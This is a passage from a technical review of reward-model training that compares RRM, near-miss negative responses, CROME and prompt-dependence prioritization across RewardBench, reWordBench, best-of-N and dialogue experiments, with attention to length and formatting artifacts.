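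To see what the models had learned, Liu and colleagues sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it and added the phrase to each one with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. They then counted how often the best-of-N winner contained it. Because they added the phrase at random, any excess among the winners must come from the reward model's preference for it.

If 5% of responses contain the phrase and the reward model's scores don't depend on it, best-of-N sampling will select a response with the phrase 5% of the time. At the other extreme, if the reward model always scores responses with the phrase above those without it, best-of-N will select one whenever any candidate has it, which is 34% of the time with 8 candidates and 96% with 64.

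Liu and colleagues found that RRM chose responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. They plot the shares without giving exact numbers, and they claim only that RRM is more robust, not that it ignores the phrase. Still, this is the clearest evidence that training on borrowed responses can weaken an artifact's influence when a reward model compares responses to the same prompt. Best-of-N with ordinary candidates provides less clear evidence because length and quality may be correlated among those candidates.

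In a second test, they put 10% of the chosen responses entirely in bold type and then added an emoji to the end of a random 10%. RRM again did better, but they measured only the preference for the emoji. The test shows that RRM can weaken the preference for one planted artifact while another is present in the data, but not whether it weakened the preference for bold type.

Both artifacts are also easy cases, because a fixed phrase or an emoji is either there or not, and it is unrelated to how good the response is. RRM's theory, by contrast, starts from the case where artifact and quality are so closely correlated that ordinary data can't separate them. Planting an artifact mostly on the better responses would have been a harder test, and closer to how length and formatting behave in real data.

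### Results from other groups

Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM as a baseline for CROME, their method based on rewritten responses. They used UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs, instead of the large RLHFlow mixture. They trained three base models, each as both a pairwise model and a Bradley-Terry model, and averaged three training runs for the largest.

Lu and colleagues trained only Bradley-Terry models, using 70,000 random pairs from the RLHFlow mixture. Apart from their squared loss for ties, they kept the settings that Liu and colleagues recommend.

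The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy from the ordinary model to RRM, in percentage points:

| Study | Base model | Format | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9B | Pairwise | +3.5 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B | Pairwise | +1.2 | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9B | Pairwise | +1.3 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
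| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9B | Bradley-Terry | +4.3 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Pairwise | +3.9 | +12.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Bradley-Terry | +5.5 | +13.4 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B | Pairwise | +12.5 | +10.4 | +5.6 | +32.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B | Bradley-Terry | +1.4 | +11.1 | −0.1 | −5.9 |
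| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B | Bradley-Terry | 0.0 | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9B | Bradley-Terry | +1.3 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

RRM improved Chat Hard scores every time, across three groups, two formats and different training data. This is the most reliable finding about RRM, and it fits the idea that mismatched pairs mainly teach a model to notice when a response answers a different prompt. Results from CROME, which has no mismatched pairs, also support this idea. CROME beat RRM on average accuracy with all three base models and in both formats, but did worse on Chat Hard in three of the six cases.

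The large gain for the small pairwise model deserves little weight. The ordinary version got fewer than half of the pairs right in three of the four categories, so it had hardly learned the task, and almost any extra training might have helped.

Safety and Reasoning are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues' 9B model gained in Safety and lost in Reasoning, while Lu and colleagues found the reverse with the same base model and data from the same mixture. This looks like a contradiction until we compare the scores themselves:

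| Model, 9B | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Liu and colleagues | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| Ordinary, Lu and colleagues | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| RRM, Liu and colleagues | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| RRM, Lu and colleagues | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 84.4 |

The two RRM models are within 3 points of each other in every category, although one group had ten times as many original pairs. The ordinary models differ by about 11 points in Safety and 12 in Reasoning. Most of the difference in RRM's reported effects therefore comes from the baselines. The close match between the RRM models may be a coincidence, but the results show that comparing RRM with one ordinary model can establish little about its effects.

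The squared loss could still have contributed to the drop in Safety, since it makes wrong ties between refusals and dangerous instructions more damaging. Lu and colleagues' 2B model also fell in Safety, from 83.24% to 68.92%. None of the other eight comparisons showed a drop of more than 3 points. They didn't try a different loss for the ties, however, so its effect is uncertain.

RRM's improvement also depends on how one averages the categories. For Lu and colleagues' 2B model, RRM raised the plain average by only 0.01 points, but it raised the share of all pairs ranked correctly from 72.46% to 75.51%, above the 74.54% reached by the method Lu and colleagues propose.

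### Reworded inputs

Srivastava and colleagues also compared the 9B models on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench items in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as by paraphrasing them or adding typos or quotation marks. They rebuilt the reWordBench data from the published instructions, with advice from the benchmark's creators, because the creators had not released the original.

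| 9B model | Held-out pairs (%) | RewardBench (%) | reWordBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pairwise | 74.55 | 81.22 | 59.97 |
| RRM, pairwise | 75.20 | 82.54 | 64.68 |
| Ordinary, Bradley-Terry | 74.60 | 79.14 | 61.48 |
| RRM, Bradley-Terry | 74.75 | 83.46 | 65.69 |

RRM hardly changed accuracy on held-out pairs, as we would expect if ordinary data can't distinguish a model that relies on artifacts from one that doesn't. On reWordBench, RRM gained more than 4 points in both formats without training on any of these alterations.

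Part of that gain may reflect better accuracy in general. With the pairwise model, the gap between the two benchmarks narrowed from 21 points to 18, so RRM became less sensitive to rewording. With the Bradley-Terry model, RRM improved by roughly the same amount on the original and altered items, so the gap stayed at about 18 points.

### A less favorable best-of-N result

Srivastava and colleagues' best-of-N experiment is harder to reconcile with the original results. They had Gemma-2-9B-IT answer all 2,985 RewardBench prompts, let each pairwise reward model choose a response, and asked GPT-4 which choice was better. With 32 candidates, CROME's choice beat the ordinary model's 44.8% of the time and lost 21.9%, and the rest were ties. Against RRM, CROME won 45.5% and lost 22.0%.

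If RRM had chosen noticeably better responses than the ordinary model, CROME's lead over RRM should have been smaller than its lead over the ordinary model. The two leads were also about the same with 4, 8 and 16 candidates. This evidence is indirect, since Srivastava and colleagues don't report a comparison of RRM with the ordinary model. But Liu and colleagues found only small gains in the plain win rate, and large gains only after adjusting for length. If GPT-4 somewhat favored longer responses here, that could have hidden a similar improvement.

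Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar test on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. They counted an attack as successful when the chosen response complied with a harmful prompt. With 2 candidates, attacks succeeded 32.8% of the time under the ordinary model and 32.5% under RRM. With 32 candidates, the rates rose to 42.1% and 41.7%, so RRM did almost nothing to prevent the increase. CROME's rate with 32 candidates was slightly lower, at 39.4%.

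### Which ties work best?

Srivastava and colleagues also tested ties in CROME, training versions with different kinds of ties and one with none. All the versions with ties did better than the one without. In the original RRM experiment, by contrast, leaving out the ties made little difference. Ties may matter more in CROME, since its rewrites can introduce new artifacts and it has no mismatched pairs to balance them.

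Ties under an unrelated prompt, the kind closest to RRM's, gave the best average on RewardBench and the best result on Chat Hard. But the best result on reWordBench came from ties that kept the original prompt and paired the chosen response with a rewrite of the rejected one.

The theory of gated rewards predicts something like this. A tie under the original prompt shows the reward model that style shouldn't matter between two good answers, which a tie under an unrelated prompt does not. This is closer to what reWordBench measures. Although the rewrites were imperfect, the model apparently learned something from them that it could not learn from borrowed responses.

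### More data or different data?

RRM had more training data than the ordinary model in all of these comparisons, which weakens them. In the original experiment, RRM was trained on 2.4 million examples and the ordinary model on 700,000. Both models trained in batches of 128 for one pass, so RRM received about 18,750 updates and the ordinary model about 5,500.

Liu and colleagues address part of this concern. They found that reward models trained best with one pass over the data, which suggests that the ordinary model wouldn't have gained from seeing the same pairs again. But the ordinary model might also have improved if new ordinary pairs had brought its total to 2.4 million. The improvement probably wouldn't have been in the same categories, because ordinary pairs don't specifically train a model to reject answers to a different instruction.

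Srivastava and colleagues' comparison of RRM and CROME is closer to fair, because both methods expand the data about three and a half times. With the 9B pairwise model, CROME averaged 87.84% on RewardBench and RRM 82.54%, with most of the difference in Safety and Reasoning. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote CROME's new responses, so the training data included a capable outside model's judgments about quality, while RRM only rearranges responses that a developer already has. When Srivastava and colleagues used the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT for the rewrites, CROME's lead shrank to 2.6 points, which suggests that part of the original lead came from using Gemini.

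## Are responses to random prompts too easy to reject?

Most of RRM's borrowed responses come from prompts unrelated to the current one. If a prompt asks for a lentil soup recipe, a reward model can reject tax advice because it mentions deductions and not lentils, without checking whether the response gives the recipe the user asked for. Mismatched pairs may therefore teach a model little beyond matching topic words.

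Liu and colleagues partly agree. They write that most of the added comparisons can be too easy for a reward model to learn from, so they discard those that an ordinary model already gets right. But their filter can only select from the pairs that shuffling produces. Suppose every prompt in a dataset of 700,000 has 100 close relatives, such as other requests for lentil soup. With two random partners, a prompt would be grouped with a relative about 0.03% of the time, or in roughly 200 groups across the dataset. Almost all of the mismatched pairs that survive the filter would therefore still be off topic, and hard only for some other reason, such as length.

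### What a model can learn from an off-topic response

Mismatched pairs lose most of their effect once a reward model can compare topics, because off-topic responses then trail by a wide margin.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, give a simple example in which random responses teach a model about topics and nothing else. Each response has a topic $t$ and is either correct or incorrect. The share of correct responses is the same for every prompt and topic. In each training pair, the chosen response was written for the prompt $x$ and the rejected one comes from anywhere in the dataset. Up to a constant for each prompt, the score that fits such pairs best is

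$$s(x,t,c) = \log\frac{p_x(t)\,b(c)}{p(t)\,b(c)} = \log\frac{p_x(t)}{p(t)}.$$

Here $p_x(t)$ is the share of responses to this prompt that are on topic $t$, $p(t)$ is that topic's share of the whole dataset, and $b(c)$ is the share of responses with correctness $c$ (correct or incorrect). $b(c)$ cancels out because correct responses are as common among responses to this prompt as in the whole dataset. If 90% of the responses to the soup prompt are about soup, compared with 1% of the dataset, every soup recipe gets $\log 90 = 4.5$ points, even one that leaves out the lentils.

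Now suppose the rejected response is a copy of the chosen one with its correctness reversed. Both responses are then on the same topic, so only correctness can explain the label. If 80% of the chosen responses are correct, the best-fitting reward model scores a correct response $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ points above an incorrect one, even though 20% of the labels are wrong.

The example leaves out that RRM also trains on the original pairs and can learn about correctness from them. Reward models also seem to learn more from random responses in practice than the example suggests. RRM improved on Chat Hard, where many of the wrong responses answer a similar instruction. Li and colleagues also cite a text reward model that Fan and colleagues trained in 2026 without any preference labels. Its chosen responses were the real continuations of web texts, and its rejected ones were continuations of other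 texts in the same batch.

### The same weakness in dialogue research

Dialogue researchers ran into this problem years earlier. They trained models to judge whether a reply fits a conversation, usually with real replies as the right answers and replies from random conversations as the wrong ones. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) describes two faults in this practice. Models learn to judge a reply by how much its content resembles the conversation, and some random replies do fit, so their labels are wrong.

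They tested several sources of wrong replies on DailyDialog++, a dataset with two test sets. In one, the wrong replies are random. In the other, people wrote wrong replies that deliberately resemble the conversation. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, in percent:

| Wrong replies in training | Test with similar wrong replies | Test with random wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
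| Random | 77.8 | 89.3 |
| Chosen from a training batch by similarity | 79.1 | 89.3 |
| Found by a keyword search of the dataset | 84.4 | 87.7 |
| Generated from keywords in the conversation | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| Written by people | 91.2 | 88.0 |

Training on random replies taught the model to reject random replies well, but it was much worse at rejecting similar ones. Picking the most similar replies from a training batch hardly helped, probably because a batch contains few good candidates. RRM's filter has a similar limitation. Searching the whole dataset for similar replies helped considerably more.

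The model trained on human-written replies had an advantage, since people had written the test replies in the same way. A fairer test compares the models' scores with human ratings of about 1,500 replies, most of them from real dialogue systems. The correlation was 0.30 for the model trained on random replies, 0.35 for the one trained on human-written replies and 0.38 for the one trained on replies generated from keywords. Training on similar wrong replies did help, but all three correlations are modest.

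Gupta and colleagues found that models relying on shared content also made the opposite mistake of giving low scores to good but indirect replies. If someone asks "Will you join us for the concert?", a forecast of rain is a sensible answer that shares almost no words with the question.

Later work also suggests that random replies are too easy to reject. In *Pneg* (2022), a model trained on random replies from another dataset, PersonaChat, scored 0.815 on a test with random wrong replies and 0.316 on a harder test. *DRE* (2025), a method for evaluating dialogue, includes wrong replies that borrow words from the conversation without answering it.

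These results probably overstate the problem for reward models. The weakest dialogue models were trained with random replies as their only wrong answers, while RRM's training data also includes hundreds of thousands of ordinary pairs in which both responses are on topic. Today's reward models also start from far more capable language models than BERT.

### Changing one constraint

A harder kind of borrowed response comes from a prompt that closely resembles the one at hand but asks for something different. Such a near-miss response can be accurate, well written and on topic, and still fail to do what the user asked. A developer can make one as follows:

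1. Take a prompt and a good response to it.
2. Change one requirement in the prompt.
3. Obtain a good response to the changed prompt.
4. Check that this response fails the original prompt.
5. Label it as rejected under the original prompt, with the original response as chosen.

Suppose the original prompt asks for a lentil soup recipe without dairy, and the changed prompt asks for one without gluten. The response to the original prompt is a soup with barley, which contains gluten but no dairy. The response to the changed prompt is a soup finished with cream. The two recipes can then compete under both prompts:

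| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup without dairy | Soup with barley | Soup with cream |
| Lentil soup without gluten | Soup with cream | Soup with barley |

Matching topic words can't distinguish the two recipes because both mention lentils, onions and stock. The reward model has to detect the cream and classify it as dairy.

The check in step 4 matters because a good response to the changed prompt might also satisfy the original one. A soup of lentils, carrots and water has neither dairy nor gluten. If the model in step 3 wrote that recipe, then without the check, the label would train the reward model to penalize a good answer.

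The second row of the table is optional, but without it a reward model could learn that cream is bad under every prompt. With both rows, each recipe wins once and loses once, so a score based only on the response can do no better than chance, as with the swapped soup and tax answers.

Near misses also penalize a gated reward, which counts length only when a response is on topic. Both recipes are on topic under both prompts, so length always counts. If the cream recipe earns 2 more points for its length, the reward scores the correct recipe 2 points higher in one row and 2 points lower in the other. Its average loss is 1.13, compared with 0.69 if length didn't count. Random mismatched pairs and ties don't penalize a gated reward this way.

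A model could fit both rows by counting length only when a recipe is on topic and meets the dietary requirement. It would still prefer a padded dairy-free recipe to a concise one. Near misses therefore reduce the number of comparisons that an artifact can decide, but they don't remove its influence when both responses do everything the user asked.

### Finding near misses in an existing dataset

Large preference datasets already contain many similar prompts, so a developer may not need to write new ones. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from such prompts. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then paired prompts whose lists had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The upper limit was meant to exclude prompts that ask for the same thing. In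 one pair, the first prompt asks for the primary colors in the subtractive color model (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in the additive model (red, green and blue).

They took prompts from four datasets, which cover question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing, and trained reward models on them from LLaMA-7B, an early open language model. The table shows how often the models preferred the right response:

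| Reward model | Ordinary test pairs (%) | Near misses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.6 | 53.6 |
| Synonyms in training, averaged scores in use | 75.9 | 57.3 |
| Trained on near misses | 76.6 | 64.2 |
| People | – | 82.8 |

The standard models were right about three-quarters of the time on ordinary pairs but hardly better than chance on near misses. In the second row, Shen and colleagues replaced some words in the training responses with synonyms, and later averaged each response's score with those of similar training examples. Training on near misses improved accuracy on near misses about three times as much, though they call this comparison unfair because that model had been trained on the test's format. Near-miss training barely improved accuracy on ordinary pairs, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed both the weakness and the improvement.

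Some of the near misses have doubtful labels. The human figure comes from a majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 examples, and even that vote disagreed with the labels about a sixth of the time. In one paraphrasing example, both prompts are tweets about EJ Manuel being the first quarterback picked, and either response would be a fair paraphrase of either tweet. Automatic selection by similarity can't rule out such cases.

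Shen and colleagues also used two of the reward models to train policies on questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Human raters scored the policies' answers to 500 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Usefulness rose from 50.9 with the standard reward model to 57.8 with the one trained on near misses, while relevance stayed at about 92. The policy had rarely strayed off topic to begin with, so a reward model that only checked the topic would have had little to correct. On MT-Bench, the score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 for single questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 for longer conversations.

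These results are encouraging, but they come from small and now outdated models, and Shen and colleagues didn't train a reward model on random borrowed responses for comparison. Liu and colleagues contrast RRM with this work on the grounds that RRM uses "organic data" from the dataset. That distinguishes RRM from the synonym method, but Shen and colleagues' near misses also consist of existing prompts and responses. RRM and the near-miss method differ mainly in how they choose which prompts to borrow from. A developer who already trains on mismatched pairs could borrow some responses from similar prompts instead of random ones and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

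### Having a language model write them

Searching a dataset finds only the near misses it already contains. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead generated new ones to train the reward model behind a family of Nvidia reasoning models. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic. A newer version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, answered the rewritten prompt, and they used its answer as the rejected response to the original prompt. The chosen response came from the older, weaker DeepSeek-V3.

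The stronger model was deliberately chosen to write the rejected responses. If a weaker model had written them, a reward model could have identified the preferred response by its writing quality. With the stronger model writing them, better writing favors the wrong response, so the reward model has to use the prompt. Wang and colleagues took the idea of pairing a stronger model's bad responses with a weaker model's good ones from Park and colleagues' *OffsetBias* (2024). *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) likewise used responses to altered instructions as rejected examples, but to train a language model as a judge.

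Wang and colleagues also tried asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers, but report that this didn't work. They don't explain why. A model asked for a subtle mistake may make an obvious one, or none at all. A model given an altered prompt can answer it as well as possible, and the answer is wrong only as a response to the original prompt. Deliberately bad responses can still be useful, as CROME's rewrites showed. Weakening an existing answer may be easier to control than writing a subtly wrong one from scratch.

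It is hard to say how much the near misses contributed to Nvidia's results. About 46,000 of the 82,000 training pairs came from two public datasets with human labels, and the remaining 36,000 or so include the near misses. The final reward model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 89.7% on Chat Hard, and a version with 7 billion scored 85.1%. Both are far above the 65.6% of the original 9-billion-parameter RRM, but the base models and the human-labeled data differed too. Wang and colleagues' reward-model ablations compare base models of different sizes and types, but don't test removing the near misses.

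### A direct comparison with images

Li and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, though their reward models judge captions and images. For captions, the input includes an image, and the chosen response is a caption a person wrote for it. The rejected response is either a caption from another image or an altered version of the chosen one. For example, the fence in "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become blue. The altered caption is like a near miss because it would be correct for a slightly different image.

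For images, they follow the near-miss recipe more closely. They change a detail in a prompt, such as the color of a motorcycle, and have an image generator draw both prompts from the same random starting point, so that the two pictures are otherwise similar. The picture for the changed prompt is then the rejected response to the original. The table shows how the resulting reward models did on new examples of the kind they had trained on, and on separate benchmarks with other kinds of errors:

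| Response | Source of rejected responses | Same kind of example (%) | Benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Another image | 99 | 55.9 |
| Caption | Altered caption | – | 58.2 |
| Image | Unrelated prompt | 93–100 | 52.7 |
| Image | Altered prompt | 79–85 | 56.0 |
| Image | Both kinds of prompt | 79–84 | 56.2 |

Models trained on random responses learned to reject them almost perfectly, but this didn't carry over to the benchmarks. An untrained model scored 56.3% on the caption benchmark, and always giving the more common label would have scored 53.2% on the image benchmark. Models trained on near misses did better on both benchmarks, but the differences are small. Their lead of 3.3 points on the image benchmark amounts to 33 of its 1,000 pairs and could partly be chance.

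The caption experiment is also not a test of RRM. It had no ordinary preference pairs or ties, and its random captions may not have been balanced in length, whereas RRM's borrowed responses are balanced before filtering. In a later version of the dataset, captions borrowed from other images were 10% longer on average than the chosen ones.

Near misses had their own problem with length. On a part of the benchmark where length strongly affects the result, a model with 2 billion parameters that had trained mainly on altered captions scored 99.8%, while one with 8 billion scored 18.7%. The two models' scores correlated with length in opposite directions. Changing a single word keeps length from explaining the label, but Li and colleagues point out that a pair of equally long responses gives a model no information about how to treat length. Near misses of different lengths, swapped in both directions,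 would better teach the model to ignore it.

The models trained on altered captions also did poorly in best-of-N. They ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But when they chose among 16 captions that a policy had written, the chosen captions mentioned absent objects about as often as the policy's default captions. Li and colleagues then trained a model on the policy's own right and wrong responses, sorted by automatic checks. That model reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points. One of those checks also measured the result, so this doesn't show that the captions became more accurate in general. Still, it suggests that rejected responses should resemble a policy's actual mistakes, and a small change to the prompt doesn't guarantee that.

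### What near misses cost

Random borrowing needs only a shuffle. Near misses can take almost as little compute if a simple rule can make them. Li and colleagues produced 22,000 pairs of captions in 10 seconds on one processor core, but their 1,212 image pairs took 5 hours of GPU time. For chat, a language model has to rewrite the prompt, answer the new version and check the answer. At three calls per pair, replacing the 1.7 million comparisons that RRM added would take about 5 million calls.

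Checking borrowed responses is hardest, and matters most, when the two prompts are similar. A reward model can learn more from these pairs, but one response is also more likely to satisfy both prompts. Wang and colleagues checked the quality of their rewritten prompts by hand and with a language model. That helps show that the prompts ask for different things, but a developer must also know that the response fails the original prompt. A judge that can't reliably tell a near miss from a correct response will overlook some wrong labels.

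A generator can also leave a recognizable style in the rejected responses. In the Nemotron-Cascade pairs, one version of DeepSeek wrote the chosen responses and another wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model could lower its loss by learning to tell the two versions apart. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on pairs with a human-written chosen caption and a policy-written rejected one scored 36.0% on a benchmark where guessing would give about 50%. In best-of-N, it picked captions with more invented objects than random selection did. When the chosen response was the policy's own caption and the rejected one was an altered copy of it, the score was 68.9%, about the same as when human captions were paired with altered copies. Having the same model write both responses is a sensible precaution, and using each pair in both directions, so that each response is chosen once and rejected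 once, removes any remaining advantage from style.

Newly written near misses also do less to correct the artifacts already in a dataset. Random borrowing dilutes a bias towards bold type, but near misses from a generator that never uses bold type can't dilute it. Near misses taken from the dataset avoid this drawback and need no generator, but the dataset must contain enough similar prompts. Gupta and colleagues warn that a better search also finds more responses that happen to fit the prompt.

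None of these studies compares random and near-miss responses in equal numbers for a text reward model trained on preference pairs. Li and colleagues compare their caption models after equal numbers of training pairs, but on a different kind of task. In the dialogue experiments, the harder training sets combined five similar wrong replies with five random ones for each conversation, and it isn't clear whether the random baseline also used ten wrong replies. Training on the mixed sets lowered accuracy on random replies by at most about 2 points, which suggests that a developer can add near misses without making the model much worse at rejecting random responses.

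## Are there other ways to make the reward depend on the prompt?

Borrowed responses come with labels that no judge gave, and some of those labels are wrong. Two other methods use only the original preference pairs. Mao and colleagues estimate how much of a reward model's preference in each pair does not depend on the prompt, and train less on pairs where that part is already large. Lu and colleagues estimate how well each response fits its prompt and train the model to reward a good fit.

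### Splitting a reward gap in two

Mao and colleagues split the reward gap between two responses in the same way as the reward itself:

$$\Delta r(x) = \Delta r_1(x) + \Delta r_2.$$

Here $\Delta r_1$ is the prompt-related part and $\Delta r_2$ is the response-only part. The split isn't unique yet, because we could add 5 points to one part and subtract them from the other without changing their sum.

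Mao and colleagues average probabilities of winning over many prompts instead of averaging rewards, because a few extreme rewards can distort an average. Suppose one response scores a million points under 0.1% of prompts and zero under the rest, while another scores zero under that 0.1% and 1 point under the rest. The first averages 1,000 points and the second 0.999, although the second is better under 99.9% of prompts.

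They justify their split with mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. Imagine drawing four preference labels for a pair of responses, each with a different probability that the first response wins:

| Label | Probability that the first response wins |
|---|---|
| $W$ | From the whole reward gap |
| $\tilde{W}$ | From the whole gap, averaged over the prompts that could go with the pair |
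| $Z$ | From the prompt-related part |
| $\tilde{Z}$ | From the response-only part |

The split has to meet two conditions:

$$I(Z; \tilde{W}) = 0, \qquad I(\tilde{Z}; \tilde{W}) = I(\tilde{Z}; W).$$

Under the first condition, the prompt-related label carries no information about which response the model prefers on average across prompts. Under the second, the response-only label carries as much information about that average preference as about the preference given the actual prompt. Mao and colleagues prove that the second condition holds whenever $\Delta r_2$ depends only on the responses.

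A useless split also meets both conditions. If the prompt-related part is infinitely large for every pair and the response-only part infinitely negative, neither label ever varies, so neither reveals anything. To exclude this, they look for the split that makes $Z$ as unpredictable as possible, and prove that the following rule gives an optimal one:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every pair}.$$

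Like a handicap in sport, the response-only part is the number of points we have to take from the favored response to make the two responses evenly matched across prompts.

The handicap rule is sensible, but the information-theoretic conditions don't uniquely determine it. They constrain averages over the whole dataset, so another split could favor the first response slightly in some pairs and the second in others and still be optimal.

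### Estimating the parts without another model

A larger handicap always lowers the favorite's average chance of winning, so a binary search can find the handicap that brings it to 50%. Suppose a reward model prefers the full tax answer to the terse one by 3 points under the tax prompt and by 1 point under each of several random prompts. We give the tax prompt half the weight and the random prompts the other half. The full answer wins 84% of the time on average with no handicap, 7% with a handicap of 5, and 40% with 2.5. The search keeps halving the interval until it reaches 2. The response-only part of the 3-point preference is then 2 points, and the prompt-related part is 1 point.

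The weights affect the result. In theory, each prompt's weight should reflect how likely it was to produce these two responses. A developer who has the language model that wrote the responses can calculate that likelihood. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. If the tax prompt had only a tenth of the weight, the response-only part in the example would be 1.16 points instead of 2. If it had all the weight, the whole gap would count as response-only.

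The method uses the reward model being trained to compute all the scores, so it needs no second model. It needs extra computation, because the model has to score both responses under several prompts. The inputs are the same as in a mismatched tie, but Mao and colleagues only measure the difference between the two scores and don't train the model to remove it.

### Choosing which pairs to train on

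A common way to make training more efficient is to concentrate on pairs where the chosen response has only a small lead or trails the rejected one. Mao and colleagues look at the response-only part of the lead instead, which can lead to the opposite decision:

| Pair | Response-only part | Prompt-related part | Total lead | By total lead | By response-only part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer chosen | 3 | −3 | 0 | Train | Skip |
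| Short answer chosen | −1 | 4 | 3 | Skip | Train |

Training on either pair increases the total lead, but we can't control which part grows. In the first pair, the model might strengthen its already excessive preference for long answers. In the second pair, an increase in either part helps, because the model either becomes less biased against the short answer or makes better use of the prompt.

Training then repeats four steps:

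1. Draw a preference pair and estimate the response-only part of the chosen response's lead.
2. If it is below a threshold, add the pair to the next batch. Otherwise, put the pair back in the dataset.
3. When the batch is full, update the model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Divide all the estimates from this round into a low and a high cluster, and move the threshold part of the way towards the boundary between them.

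The threshold has to move because the size of the gaps changes during training. A skipped pair can return later, but only a limited number of times.

### What prioritizing achieved

Mao and colleagues first tried the method on their two artificial datasets, using the small Llama model. On the dataset where the longer response was chosen in 80% of pairs, prioritizing raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. Prioritizing put more pairs with a short chosen response into the batches, because those pairs had smaller response-only parts. But accuracy on Chat Hard rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, which is still far below chance, so the model strongly favored misleading responses.

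On the dataset with reversed labels and added requests about length, prioritizing raised the average from 46.4% to 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from training on the original pairs alone. Part of this gain came from selecting fewer of the reversed pairs. The prompt-related part also grew for both kinds of pair, which suggests that the model learned something about the added request. RewardBench doesn't test whether the model followed such requests in new prompts.

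The main experiments used 300,000 pairs from the mixture that Liu and colleagues had used for RRM. This table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Base model | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | Ordinary | 93 | 50 | 67 | 78 | 72 |
| Llama 3, 8B | RRM | 95 | 56 | 75 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Prioritized | 96 | 59 | 81 | 89 | 82 |
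| Mistral, 7B | Ordinary | 90 | 49 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
| Mistral, 7B | RRM | 94 | 52 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Mistral, 7B | Prioritized | 94 | 56 | 69 | 81 | 75 |

Prioritizing had its largest advantage over RRM in Reasoning. Mao and colleagues argue that RRM's artificial comparisons interfere with meaningful preferences, while their method trains only on the original comparisons. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic errors, because RRM's ties train the model to overlook them. Prioritizing just stops training on a pair once the model has a strong response-only preference, and the model can keep what it has already learned.

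The ordinary models were fairly weak, though, which left more room for improvement. Lu and colleagues trained an ordinary 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on fewer pairs from the same mixture, and it averaged 83%, more than the best model in this table. The base models differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods.

Mao and colleagues also trained reward models on SHP and used them to guide Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows length-controlled and plain win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

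| Use | Ordinary | RRM | Prioritized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.5 / 38.8 | 39.5 / 40.9 | 40.6 / 42.3 |
| Best-of-4 | 33.2 / 42.5 | 35.3 / 38.4 | 38.5 / 45.0 |
| Best-of-32 | 35.8 / 45.1 | 41.1 / 44.9 | 44.7 / 48.3 |

RRM improved best-of-N results only on the length-controlled measure, while prioritizing improved both measures each time. With DPO, the two methods scored too close to tell apart on AlpacaEval, but on the second turn of MT-Bench, prioritizing scored 8.03, compared with 7.46 for RRM and 6.51 for ordinary training.

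### What the split can miss

The main limitation Mao and colleagues acknowledge is that a real reward may not be a sum of two parts. They simulated a reward that multiplies a response's fit by its length, and found that the method still mostly prioritized pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. But in this simulation, two responses that fit a prompt equally well or badly each kept half of their length score, so length still affected the reward under unrelated prompts.

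Length bias is harder to detect in a gated reward, which counts length only when a response is on topic. Suppose such a reward gives a padded tax answer 2 points more than an equally good concise one under the tax prompt, but scores the two equally under unrelated prompts. If the tax prompt has a tenth of the weight, the method attributes only 0.16 of those 2 points to the responses alone and counts the rest of the length bias as proper use of the prompt.

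Wrong labels are a second danger. If an annotator accidentally chose the worse response, a good reward model would probably prefer the other one under most prompts. The response-only part of the chosen response's lead would then be negative, so the pair would get priority, just as a useful counterexample to a bias would.

### Predicting the prompt from the response

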